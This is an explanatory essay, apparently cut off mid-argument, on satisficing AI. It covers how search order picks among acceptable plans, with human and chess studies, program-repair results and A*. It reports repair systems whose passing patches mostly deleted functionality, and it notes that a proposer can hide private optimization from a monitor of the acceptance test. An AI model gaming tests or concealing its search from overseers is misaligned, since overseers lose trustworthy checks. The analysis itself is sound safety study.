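# Accepting the First Good-Enough Plan: Search Order, Stopping Rules and Thresholds in Satisficing AI

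## What a first-acceptable satisficer is

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The word combines "satisfy" and "suffice". Herbert Simon, an American scholar of economics, psychology and computing, introduced the idea in the 1950s as a more realistic account of human choice than the economists' model, in which a person weighs every option and picks the best. AI safety researchers later became interested in satisficing because a machine that searches for the highest-scoring plan may find an extreme one that its designers never wanted. Stopping at a good-enough plan seems as if it might avoid this.

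Whether that hope holds depends on which procedure the machine uses, since "satisficing" covers several. The simplest one examines plans one at a time and accepts the first that reaches a required score. This is a first-acceptable satisficer, or "satisficer" for short. A maximizer selects the plan with the highest score.

### Simon's account

The standard theory of rational choice requires a chooser to attach a pay-off to every possible outcome and to rank all the outcomes consistently. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in any complex situation. He therefore reduced the pay-offs to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Psychologists call the boundary between them the aspiration level, or more plainly, the threshold. In Simon's example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He is satisfied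 with anything above that and turns down anything below it.

The account also covers search. Options usually come up one after another, and the chooser has to find out what each one would lead to. Under Simon's rule, the chooser accepts the first satisfactory option they evaluate. This rule also determines when the search stops, since the chooser has nothing left to look for after accepting one.

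Alongside this rule, Simon wrote, "We may, or may not, know the mechanism that determines the order of procedure," and gave an example of each case. Buyers come to the house seller in a definite sequence, so "the first satisfactory offer" has a precise meaning. A chess player who finds a forced mate will generally play it without checking whether another move also forces mate. If several moves do, it is very hard to predict which one the player will make, because nobody has a theory of the order in which the player will think of them. An AI system that generates its own plans is in the chess player's position, since the order of its options comes from whatever process generates them, not from the outside world.

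### The definition

A compact formal version comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where much early writing on AI safety appeared. In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked what it would take to build a satisficer with little impact on the world. A reader called Vaniver objected in the comments that Armstrong's satisficer had a utility function but no threshold, and listed what a well-specified satisficer needs. With slightly different letters, the ingredients are:

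- a score function $u$, which gives every possible plan $x$ a number $u(x)$;
- a threshold $t$;
- a proposal sequence $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$, the order in which plans come up for evaluation.

The satisficer computes $u(x_1)$, then $u(x_2)$, and so on, and stops at the first plan $x_k$ whose score $u(x_k)$ is at least $t$. It outputs $x_k$.

The three ingredients together determine which plan the satisficer will return, but $u$ and $t$ alone determine only the acceptable set, meaning all the plans that would pass if the satisficer got to them. Suppose three offers will come in for Simon's house, of $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000. If they arrive in that order, the seller takes $16,000. If they arrive in the reverse order, the seller takes $25,000, even though the seller's preferences and threshold haven't changed. The order can change the result unless the acceptable set contains only one plan.

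Economists define the procedure in nearly the same way. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) defines a satisficer as someone who goes down an ordered list and takes the first item that is no worse than a satisfactory threshold. The paper also considers an observer who knows which items are on the list but not their order. This observer can only identify the items that would be chosen under some ordering. For a satisficer, those are all the acceptable items, since any of them might have come first.

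If the search order is random, the satisficer's choice is random too, and its probabilities come from the order. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) gives an example with three options, of which a and b are acceptable and c is not. Each of the six possible orders has a probability, and those in which a comes before b add up to 3/8, so the satisficer picks a with probability 3/8 and b with probability 5/8. It never picks c, even though c comes first in more than a third of cases. The paper also shows that satisficing is compatible with every possible record of choices if the theorist may assume any distribution of search orders for each set of options. The proof assumes that every option is acceptable and that each option comes first as often as it was chosen. A description of a satisficer therefore predicts nothing about choices without an assumption about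 the search order.

That is one reason experimenters testing the theory look at more than final choices. *Satisficing*, a survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), describes an experiment from Caplin, Dean and Martin's *Search and Satisficing* in which participants indicated at each moment which option they preferred. Most searched item by item and stopped once they found something above a certain level. So the procedure describes much of how people behave, at least in a laboratory task with numerical values.

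The definition still needs a rule for when no option passes, and economists differ on what it should be. Rubinstein and Salant have the chooser take the last item on the list, while Aguiar and colleagues have the chooser take the best one. Simon let the chooser look for more options or lower the aspiration level. The choice of rule matters for an AI planner because, under the rule "otherwise take the best you have seen", a threshold that no plan can reach turns the satisficer into a maximizer over everything it has examined. A planner that does nothing when no plan passes avoids this problem, but it may often be useless.

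Vaniver also mentioned natural extensions in which the next proposal depends on how earlier ones scored, or the sequence contains randomness, which makes the output a probability distribution over plans. Both are realistic for AI, where the plans come from a generating process, the proposer, that may learn from its failures. Few designers could write down the resulting sequence in advance.

### Two other procedures with the same name

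Much of the confusion about satisficing in AI comes from the fact that writers use the word for at least two other procedures.

One of them is maximizing a utility function that flattens out. Suppose an AI system gets more utility for each paperclip up to nine, and none for any beyond that. It then picks the plan with the highest expected value of min(paperclips, 9). Artinger and colleagues class such models as satisficing "without search". Their survey includes a similar model from 1968, in which a decision maker minimizes the probability of bankruptcy. That amounts to maximizing a utility function with a single step. Simon is partly responsible for the overlap, because one of his defenses of the two-valued pay-off was that it could approximate a utility function with steeply diminishing returns.

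The other procedure sets a bound on expected utility. The agent may adopt any policy whose expected utility reaches the bound, and no rule picks among those policies. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) uses this sense, with the example of an agent whose utility is linear in paperclips and whose target is nine. A 90% chance of ten paperclips has an expected value of nine, so the agent can accept it.

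A capped maximizer instead values that 90% chance at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it prefers a plan with a 99% chance, which it values at 8.91, and prefers one with a 99.9% chance still more. Extra certainty of having nine paperclips always adds value, even though a tenth paperclip would not, and Armstrong imagined the maximizer obsessively counting the ones it had. A commenter on the same post gave a contrasting case, a gamble with a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> of yielding 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the gamble clears a bound of nine, but the capped maximizer values it at practically zero and much prefers making nine paperclips.

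A first-acceptable satisficer can use expected utility as its score. It then has the same acceptable set as the agent with the bound, including the absurd gamble, and adds only the proposal sequence, which determines which acceptable plan it picks. Several of Armstrong's commenters noticed that the bound alone leaves this choice open. One pointed out that an agent with two satisfactory options needs a tie-breaker, and another that a satisficing agent is not well defined until someone says what it does with two ways of reaching its goal. Satisficers normally face this choice, while maximizers face it only in the rare case where two plans tie exactly for first place.

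### Acceptance tests in AI safety

AI planning programs used thresholds long before their safety became a common concern. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, contrast the classical approach of looking for plans guaranteed to achieve certain goals with a newer approach of looking for plans with high expected utility. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. One standard they mention for such a robot is effectively a threshold, requiring it to reach its goal with sufficient probability while avoiding disastrous states with near certainty.

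The most developed safety proposal of this kind is "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee, ideally a formal proof, that the system or its output satisfies the specification according to the world model. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates software from the programming language C into Rust. The specification requires that the new program be equivalent to the old one and free of certain classes of security holes, and the world model covers the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

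Together the three components make up an acceptance test, and the language model is the proposer. When the guarantee is a probability, the threshold is the probability that society demands. Dalrymple and colleagues insist in a footnote that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". A system that has fully met its specification gains nothing by optimising further. But their definition has no rule for choosing among outputs that pass, and they say the approach is agnostic about how the AI system under test was produced. This is an advantage for the guarantee, which holds even if nobody understands how the system works internally, and it also leaves the search order entirely open.

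Usually many outputs will pass, because a specification constrains some properties of a plan and leaves the rest free. For example, many Rust programs are equivalent to a given C program, but they differ in speed, readability and anything else the specification does not mention. A specification that only one plan could satisfy would practically have to spell out that plan, so there would be no point in searching for it.

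Harmful plans get into the acceptable set because some of the free properties matter. For example, a translated program passes the test even if it has a kind of security hole that nobody listed. The problem is much worse for open-ended tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, and point out that "harm" is vague and depends on many facts about the world. Designers can often find a proxy that is easier to measure and tracks harm well in ordinary situations, but it may stop tracking harm once a system optimizes for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Designers can also write a conservative specification that excludes every harmful plan along with many harmless ones, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a general-purpose system. A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* gave a cruder example. If the goal is ten paperclips, both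 "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" pass, and the satisficer may well choose "whatever showed up first in its search algorithm".

A mistaken world model can also let harmful plans through, even if the specification is perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%.

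### Why designers like it

The first attraction of satisficing is that it takes less computation. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game chess positions. He estimated that there were about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight for each player. He examined fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly winning line and checking only the replies that bore on it. This was one person's rough experiment, but the reason for the saving is general. A satisficer only has to establish that a plan is good enough, while a maximizer has to show that no other plan is better. The satisficer's score function can also be much cruder, since it only has to place each plan on the correct side of the threshold.

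Formal proofs increase this advantage. Dalrymple and colleagues note that finding a proof can be extremely hard, while a program that checks one needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. A designer can therefore use a powerful but not fully trusted system to search for proofs, and trust only the checker.

The second attraction is that satisficing seems modest. In 2011 Armstrong contrasted a maximizer, which tries to get as much utility as possible from the universe, with a satisficer, which is content once it reaches its level, but he also argued that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer. By 2015 he had a more basic objection. He held that nothing in the definition of a satisficer makes it use as little effort as it can or disturb the world no more than necessary, though many people picture it that way. Designers who want that behavior have to define it and build it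 into the agent.

The formula supports his claim. It has no term for effort or side effects, and the condition $u(x) \ge t$ sets a minimum score but no maximum. If any plan is acceptable, the plan that a maximizer would choose is acceptable too, and a satisficer will return that plan if its proposer proposes it first.

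## How the search order picks among acceptable plans

A satisficing AI stops at the first acceptable plan it finds, so the search order alone determines which one it outputs. Any acceptable plan can be the output if the search reaches it before the others.

Few real search orders are arbitrary, though. Usually some property makes certain plans come up early: they are cheap, or familiar, or quick to generate. Call that quantity $g$, and suppose the list runs from the plan with the most $g$ to the plan with the least. The satisficer stops at some plan $x_k$. Any plan with more $g$ than $x_k$ stood earlier in the list, and the satisficer must have rejected it, since otherwise the search would have ended there. So no acceptable plan has more $g$ than $x_k$, which means that $x_k$ solves

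$$\max_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x) \ge t .$$

This is an ordinary constrained maximization problem. The satisficer solves it without comparing plans because the process that ordered the list already ranked them by $g$. If $g$ is the score $u$ itself and at least one plan passes, the constraint has no effect and the satisficer returns the same plan a maximizer would.

Conversely, for any search order, we can define $g$ as how early a plan comes up, and the satisficer then picks the plan with the highest $g$ among the acceptable ones. This is trivial by itself, since nobody cares about positions on a list. It matters when the early plans share a property that people care about.

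### Six plans for a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse must cut its energy bill by at least 10%, and an AI planner has six plans it could test. Each plan's score is the percentage it saves, and the threshold is 10. The table also lists points for the effort of carrying out each plan and for its side effects. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Saving (%) | Effort | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
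| P1: thermostat schedule | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| P2: new lamps | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| P3: re-timed loading | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| P4: backup cooling and alarms off | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| P5: rewritten tenant contracts | 25 | 9 | 6 |
| P6: unpaid power drawn from a neighbour | 60 | 20 | 50 |

P1 saves too little, so the acceptable set is P2 to P6. If the planner examines the largest savings first, it starts with P6, which passes, and the warehouse uses stolen electricity. If it examines the least effort first, it rejects P1, the thermostat schedule, and then accepts P4, so the building loses its backup cooling and its alarms. If it examines the fewest side effects first, P1 and P2 tie at zero. Because P1 fails, the planner chooses P2, the new lamps, whichever of the two it examines first.

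Sorting by least effort makes the planner pick the plan with the second-worst side effects, because switching things off takes very little work. This matters because many people picture a satisficer as a lazy machine and find the laziness reassuring. Sorting by saving minus side effects can also go wrong, even though it looks like a sensible way to balance the two. It puts P5, which gives the tenants new contracts, first with 19 points, ahead of P2 and P3 with 11 each. No obvious sorting rule favors P3, but a planner trained mostly on data from shipping companies might well consider loading times first.

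The search order also determines how much the threshold affects which plan the planner returns. With the largest savings first, the planner returns P6 at every threshold up to 60%, so a manager who lowers the threshold from 40% to 10% to get a gentler plan still gets P6. With the smallest savings first, even small changes in the threshold can change the plan. A threshold of 10% gives P2, 12% gives P3 and 13% gives P4.

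In practice the planner would have no side-effects column to sort by. Someone would first have to measure side effects, and if they could do that reliably, they might put the measure into the acceptance test instead. The planner's actual order would come from its search algorithm or from a trained model's learned tendencies, and nobody would have written down the $g$ behind that order.

### Order effects in people

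Economists have studied the role of order in most detail for human choosers. Rubinstein and Salant looked at rules for choosing from a list that give the same answer whether the chooser goes through the whole list or cuts it in two, chooses from each part, and then chooses between the two winners. They proved that these are exactly the rules under which the chooser ranks the options, allowing ties, and always takes either the first or the last of the top-ranked ones.

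Satisficing fits this description with only two ranks. All the acceptable options tie for the top rank, and the first of them wins. If there are none, all the options tie for the bottom rank, and the last one wins under Rubinstein and Salant's fallback rule. So we can describe a satisficer as a maximizer that has a very coarse ranking and uses search order to break ties. The theorem also implies that a satisficer could split a long list of plans among several computers and still return the same plan, provided that it puts their winners back into list order before choosing. If it takes whichever winner arrives first, the search order also depends on the speed of each computer.

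Rubinstein and Salant ran a small survey on the orders people actually use. They asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with seven papers to consider and time to read only three. The papers were arbitrarily numbered from 1 to 7, but 79% of the students would have read paper 1 and only 14% would have read paper 5, and 39% picked papers 1, 2 and 3. This suggests that an "arbitrary" order can be highly predictable. It is not evidence of satisficing, because the question was hypothetical and involved no threshold.

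In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant (2011) proposed that people might use order-dependent rules because they can require less memory. He modelled the chooser as an automaton, a simple machine that reads the options one at a time and has a limited number of states. Its current state is its only record of the options it has passed. A satisficer needs just one state, because it stops at the first good-enough option and needs no record of earlier ones. A maximizer has to keep track of the best option so far, which takes $n-1$ states for $n$ possible options, or 999 states for a thousand possible flights. The best option of all needs no state because the machine can stop as soon as it reads it.

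Salant then proved that under any rule with fewer states than maximization, swapping the positions of at least one pair of options changes the choice. Rules that save memory in this way are therefore all subject to order effects, and satisficing is the extreme case. It produces a primacy effect, in which an acceptable option gains from moving toward the front of the list. If the fallback is to take the last option, it also produces a recency effect, in which an unacceptable option gains from moving to the end.

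His opening example is from the airline business, where a 1981 internal study at American Airlines found that travel agents booked the first flight on their computer screen 53% of the time, and a flight from the first screen almost 92% of the time. American owned the leading reservation system, so it had a reason to manipulate the order. Smaller airlines alleged that it did, and the US government later regulated the displays. The percentages don't isolate the effect of position, because a display may list the more convenient flights first, and then even a maximizer would often book the top one. Separating the effects of position and convenience would require listing the flights in random order.

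The memory argument applies only partly to AI. A computer can easily keep track of the best of a thousand plans, but it can't generate and evaluate every possible plan, and Salant's model leaves out the effort of searching.

### Watching people search

Observing the search as well as the final choice helps show whether people satisfice. Caplin and colleagues did this with a payment scheme. Their subjects, New York University undergraduates, saw a list of 10, 20 or 40 options on a screen. Each option was a dollar amount written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so finding its value took some work. Subjects could select any option and change their selection at any time during two minutes. The computer then drew a random moment from those two minutes, and in the rounds that counted for payment, each subject received the amount they had selected at that moment. This gave subjects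 a reason to keep the best option found so far selected at all times, so their selections form a record of the search. The main experiment covered 76 subjects and 1,066 lists.

If people work through the options one by one, each new selection should be worth more than the one it replaces. Almost 70% of the subjects followed this pattern in more than nine in ten of their switches, and 68 of the 76 fitted it better than nearly all simulated subjects who switched at random. The experimenters then estimated a stopping level for each version of the task. Subjects kept searching below that level and stopped above it in about 86% of cases when the sums were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% for arbitrary stopping. The satisficing model describes this behavior well but not perfectly, and a handful of subjects fitted it very badly.

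From the same record, Caplin and colleagues classified 53% of the subjects as searching from the top of the screen to the bottom. These subjects found the best option less often the further down it was. The relation was weaker and not statistically significant among the other subjects. So the search order affected which acceptable amount people ended up with, as the definition predicts.

In a smaller experiment with 21 subjects, the lists mixed short and long sums. Eight subjects combined going from simple to complex sums with searching from the top, and three followed complexity alone. This human version of least effort first did them little harm, because the experimenters had made the length of a sum independent of its value. It worked out worse for the warehouse planner, whose low-effort plans included one with bad side effects.

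The method does not record the options that a subject works out and rejects, so the researchers had to infer the order of inspection from the options that people selected along the way. They also did not assign subjects to search orders, so people who read from the top may differ from the rest in other ways.

Eye-tracking comes closer to recording the search order. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's gaze while they chose among different numbers of items under time pressure. The items people looked at early were no better or worse than the rest, but people searched certain regions of the display more often, which biased their choices. Their stopping rule combined features of satisficing and optimal search, so not everyone who stops early uses a fixed threshold.

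Most choice data contain no record of search, so researchers must assume an order. Sandorf and Campbell (2019), in *Accommodating satisficing behavior in stated choice experiments*, looked for satisficers in an Irish survey about chicken fillets. They assumed that respondents read the alternatives from left to right, and tested 944 possible satisficing rules against the answers. Only a minority of respondents seemed to satisfice throughout the survey, and maximization remained the dominant pattern. This tempers the laboratory results, but it depends on the assumed order, because a satisficer who reads in a different order can look like a maximizer with unusual preferences. Sandorf and Campbell acknowledged this dependence by repeating the analysis from right to left.

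### A test on chess players

Researchers can test for satisficing without observing the search order, and the largest such study uses chess. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, assume that people misjudge complicated options more than simple ones. Their satisficer goes through the options in random order, forms an imperfect estimate of each one's value, and takes the first whose estimate exceeds the threshold. Their maximizer draws a set of options to consider, estimates the value of each, and takes the one with the highest estimate.

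Satisficing and maximizing respond differently when one good option becomes more complicated. If a position has several winning moves and one of them, A, becomes harder to evaluate, a satisficer who looks at A is more likely to underrate it and move on, so it chooses the other winning moves more often. A maximizer chooses them less often, because its estimates of A now vary more and A more often looks better than equally good moves. An observer can therefore tell the two procedures apart by checking whether complicating A makes the other winning moves more or less likely to be chosen.

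Chess endgames suit this test because computers have solved every position with up to six pieces, so the true value of each move is known. Salant and Spenkuch took games from the website Lichess and kept the positions in which the player could force a win but could also make a move that gave up the win. This left about 227 million choices by some 237,000 experienced players. They measured a move's complexity by either the number of moves to checkmate under best play or the number of replies open to the opponent. In a separate experiment with nearly 4,000 players, people misjudged the more complex moves more often, as the theory requires.

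When one winning move was more complex, players chose the other winning moves more often, as satisficing predicts. The result held in small choice sets and in slow games, where maximizing should be easiest. Players may simply prefer quick wins, which would also lead them to avoid moves with a distant checkmate, so Salant and Spenkuch compared moves with the same distance to checkmate but different numbers of replies. The effect had the same sign. They also tested each of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand recorded choices and rejected maximization for more than 80% of them.

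This is strong evidence against maximizers who are as likely to consider a complicated move as a simple one, which the test assumes they are. A player who tends to overlook complicated moves, and then picks the best of those they noticed, would also choose simpler winning moves more often, so the study can't distinguish that player from a satisficer. It also has no data on the order in which players examined the moves. Salant and Spenkuch treat the order as random, and their prediction holds for a wide range of random orders. This makes it a good test for satisficing, but it doesn't answer Simon's question about the order in which a chess player searches.

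### Programs that repair programs

In software, unlike in the human studies, researchers can change the search order while keeping everything else the same. The best early evidence comes from automated program repair in the 2010s. A repair system starts with a set of tests and a program that fails at least one of them. It generates small changes to the code, called patches, and runs the tests on each patched version. If it stops at the first patch that passes every test, it is a first-acceptable satisficer, and the test suite is its acceptance test.

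The developers of one such system, GenProg, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, none of the reported patches even produced the right outputs on the tests. Some of the test scripts accepted any program that exited without reporting an error, whatever its output.

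Even the patches that did pass the tests were seldom correct. GenProg produced a correct patch for 2 of the 105 defects, AE for 3 of 105, and RSRepair for 2 of the 24 on which its developers tried it. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. If a feature crashes and the tests barely cover it, a patch that removes the feature stops the crash and can still pass. Some of the patches also introduced new security vulnerabilities.

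Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg, 10 for RSRepair and 27 for AE. It found correct patches for 3 defects, at least as many as any of the others. They also reran GenProg with stronger tests, and it found no patches. One likely explanation is that its search space contained hardly any correct patches. These comparisons show how many bad plans a weak test can let through, but they are little help in isolating the effect of search order, because the systems differed in several ways.

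A year later, Long and Rinard (2016) made a better comparison in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. They studied two newer systems, SPR and Prophet, which search the same space of patches and use the same tests. SPR tries patches in an order its designers wrote by hand, beginning with changes to the conditions of if-statements. Prophet uses a statistical model, trained on successful patches by human programmers, to estimate how likely each patch is to be correct. It first tries the patches with the highest estimates.

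Long and Rinard removed 36 of the benchmark's original 105 cases because they were deliberate changes, not faults, which left 69 real defects. The standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 of them. The first patch to pass was correct for 11 of those 19 defects with SPR's order and for 15 with Prophet's.

Search order matters this much because so few of the passing patches are correct. The programming language PHP had by far the largest test suite in the benchmark, with 8,471 tests, so Long and Rinard reported its results separately. The table shows their results for the standard search space. The last two columns count what SPR found when it kept searching for up to twelve hours per defect.

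| Programs | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch first, SPR | Correct patch first, Prophet | Passing patches found by SPR | Correct ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 13 | 9 | 10 | 197 | 15 |
| All others | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2,558 | 8 |

Outside PHP, roughly one passing patch in 320 was correct, so a passing patch picked at random would almost always have been wrong. PHP's stronger tests raised the share to about one in 13. The change of order helped more where the tests were weaker, raising the number of correct results from 2 to 5 out of 6 for the other programs but only from 9 to 10 out of 13 for PHP. These numbers are small, but one would expect this pattern because a strict test leaves few plans for the order to choose among.

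Long and Rinard also gave the systems larger spaces to search. The largest contained correct patches for 24 defects instead of 19, yet Prophet returned a correct patch first for only 6 of them, down from 15. For 11 of the remaining 18, a wrong patch passed the tests first and ended the search, and for 7 the twelve-hour limit ran out before any patch passed. Adding options can hurt a satisficer, which may accept a wrong plan before it reaches the right one, although it would never hurt a maximizer with a reliable score and unlimited time.

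This comparison is a clean test of search order. The candidates and the tests were the same, and the researchers knew which patches were correct because those patches matched the developers' own. But it covers only 19 defects and two systems from one research group, so it can't give a general figure for how much a good order helps. Prophet's advantage also depended on information about what good human patches look like, which the tests didn't contain, and an order without such information would not have helped.

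An AI coding agent that edits a program until the tests pass, and then stops, follows the same procedure with a language model proposing the edits. The ratios from 2016 don't apply to it, because SPR and Prophet filled in fixed templates for small edits, whereas a language model can write a patch of any length and has learned from a large amount of human code. Its early proposals probably resemble Prophet's more than GenProg's. But if the tests let many wrong patches through, the user still depends on the model's tendency to propose a correct one first, and a passing patch is little evidence of that tendency.

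### Planners and ties

In planning programs, the search order depends on details that few people would think of as decisions. Such a program is given the present situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, justify stopping at the first sequence that works on the grounds that the time needed to verify that a plan is the shortest generally grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Their example of a suitable task is theorem proving, where any valid proof is enough if one only wants to know whether the theorem is true. In that case, the search order matters only because it affects how long the search takes.

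In the warehouse, by contrast, the acceptable plans are not interchangeable. A common type of planner keeps a list of partial plans, estimates how many steps each still needs, and extends the one with the lowest estimate. Ties are frequent because the estimates are often small whole numbers, and the planner usually breaks them by choosing either the oldest or the newest of the tied partial plans.

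Suppose an engineer gives the planner a file of actions that lists "order new lamps" above "disconnect the alarms". Either action leaves the planner one step from its goal (fitting the lamps or switching off the backup cooling), so both partial plans have an estimate of one. If the planner takes the oldest partial plan first, it completes the lamps plan and stops. If it takes the newest first, it completes the alarms plan instead. Swapping the two lines in the file would reverse both results, even though nobody has expressed a preference between lamps and alarms and the acceptance test is the same throughout.

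Guaranteeing the shortest plan wouldn't remove this problem, because both plans have two steps. Ties for the best score are rare when the score is fine-grained, but a step count is very coarse, so a planner that minimizes it can have nearly as many plans to choose from as a satisficer.

This example shows that tie-breaking can matter, but not how often it does. A designer could measure that fairly easily by running the same planner many times on the same problem, with the actions listed in a different order each time, and comparing the plans. Only the order would change, so any difference in the plans would come from it. If the plans differed only in trivial ways, the designer could ignore ties for that problem.

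An example from Hansson and Mayer illustrates the designer's position. A general needs a battle plan and has two colonels who could write one. One is imaginative and promises a brilliant and safe plan in three days. The other thinks fast and can deliver within three hours, but admits that the plan will be somewhat risky. If the general already had both plans, he would almost certainly take the first. But he has neither, so he has to choose between the colonels. The designer of a satisficer chooses a proposer in much the same way, before seeing any of its plans, and the test then accepts the first good-enough plan that proposer produces.

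## How a strong search procedure brings optimization back

A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding routes, considers routes in order of their length so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. It accepts the first complete route it reaches in that order. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, that route is also the shortest. The acceptance test checks only whether a route is complete, so the optimizing comes entirely from the search order.

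### How A* optimizes

A* keeps a list of partial routes from the starting point. It gives each partial route $r$ a total $f(r) = c(r) + h(r)$, where $c(r)$ is the cost so far and $h(r)$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. It then repeatedly removes the route with the lowest total from the list. If that route ends at the destination, A* returns it and stops. Otherwise, A* extends it along every road that leads onward and adds the longer routes to the list.

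The condition is that the estimate is never too high. Computer scientists call such an estimate admissible. For road distances, the straight-line distance is admissible, since no road is shorter than a straight line.

Suppose a driver can get from a depot to a shop through either of two towns, Ashton or Brook. By road, Ashton is 2 km from the depot and 9 km from the shop, while Brook is 4 km from each. In a straight line, the shop is 5 km from Ashton and 4 km from Brook.

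| Step | Route that A* takes off the list | Total | What A* does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depot | – | Adds Ashton (2 + 5 = 7) and Brook (4 + 4 = 8) |
| 2 | Depot, Ashton | 7 | Adds the shop via Ashton (11 + 0 = 11) |
| 3 | Depot, Brook | 8 | Adds the shop via Brook (8 + 0 = 8) |
| 4 | Depot, Brook, shop | 8 | Accepts this route and stops |

After step 2, A* already had a complete 11 km route on its list. It didn't accept that route because it tests only the route at the front of the list, and Brook was ahead with a total of 8.

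The same reasoning works on any map. When A* takes a complete route of cost $C$ off the list, nothing is left to estimate, so its total is $C$ and every other total on the list is at least $C$. Any other complete route is either on the list or extends a partial route that is. Because the estimate is never too high, that complete route costs at least as much as the listed total, and therefore at least $C$. This is true even of routes that A* never looked at.

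The test checks only whether a route ends at the shop, so a detour of 300 km would pass. If a programmer wrongly entered 9 km as the estimate for Brook, Brook's total would be 13, and A* would accept the 11 km route through Ashton. The error would change the search order but leave the map and the test the same.

Better estimates make A* faster without changing the length of the route it returns. It goes almost straight to the answer with perfect estimates, but must examine every partial route shorter than the answer if its estimates are all zero. The number of options a satisficer examines is therefore a poor guide to how optimized its choice is, since a very strong proposer may need only one.

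### Measuring the hidden selection

Relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, gives a way to separate the threshold's share of the optimization from the proposer's. It needs a base distribution $B$, meaning a reference distribution over plans that people trust to be harmless on average. The plans that competent employees would suggest might serve. Let $A$ be the acceptable set, $B(A)$ the probability that a plan drawn from $B$ is acceptable, and $Q$ the distribution of the plan that the satisficer accepts. The amount of selection, in bits, is

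$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|B) = \sum_{x \in A} Q(x) \log_2 \frac{Q(x)}{B(x)} .$$

Now let $B_A$ be the base distribution restricted to acceptable plans, so that $B(x) = B(A)\,B_A(x)$ for every acceptable $x$. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|B) = \log_2 \frac{1}{B(A)} + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|B_A) .$$

The term $\log_2 1/B(A)$ depends only on the acceptance test. Because relative entropy is never negative, it is the least selection that any satisficer with this threshold can apply. Any further selection comes from the proposer, and ranges from none, if the satisficer draws plans from $B$ at random until one passes, to a lot, if it always ends up with the same rare plan.

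Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans and 100 are acceptable. The threshold requires $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of optimization, and the proposer can add up to $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. If one of the acceptable plans is catastrophic, a random draw from the base distribution picks it one time in 1,000, while a satisficer that searches in random order picks it one time in 100. Because this increase is limited, it is possible to bound the expected harm of random search. If the proposer always suggests the catastrophic plan first, the satisficer picks it every time.

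Moving the threshold doesn't fix this. If a stricter threshold lets only 10 plans through, it requires 6.6 bits of selection and leaves up to 3.3 to the proposer. A proposer that always delivers the same passing plan still applies about 10 bits in total. A lower threshold leaves more of the selection to the proposer. In the warehouse example, five of the six plans passed, so if all six are equally likely, the threshold accounts for only 0.26 bits and a fixed search order adds 2.3.

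The measure gives the amount of selection but not its direction. In the example with 1,000 plans, a proposer that always suggests the dullest acceptable plan also adds 6.6 bits. Some of the selection a proposer adds may even be useful. In the patch experiments outside PHP, about one passing patch in 320 was correct, so returning a correct one every time would take roughly 8.3 bits beyond what the tests supply. The measure also depends on the choice of base distribution $B$, and nobody has a trusted one for a general-purpose planner.

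Some of the selection may happen before a plan reaches the acceptance test. Suppose a proposer privately drafts $n$ plans from a very large base distribution, scores them all, and submits only the best. If no scores tie, this selection amounts to $\log_2 n - \frac{n-1}{n}\log_2 e$ bits, or about 8.5 bits for 1,000 drafts. If one plan in ten is acceptable, the threshold accounts for 3.3 of those bits and the private drafting for the other 5.2. An observer monitoring the acceptance test would record one proposal and one acceptance, with no sign of the search.

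### Would an extreme plan come early?

So far this shows only that a satisficer can return an extreme plan. Several writers have argued that a capable one is likely to.

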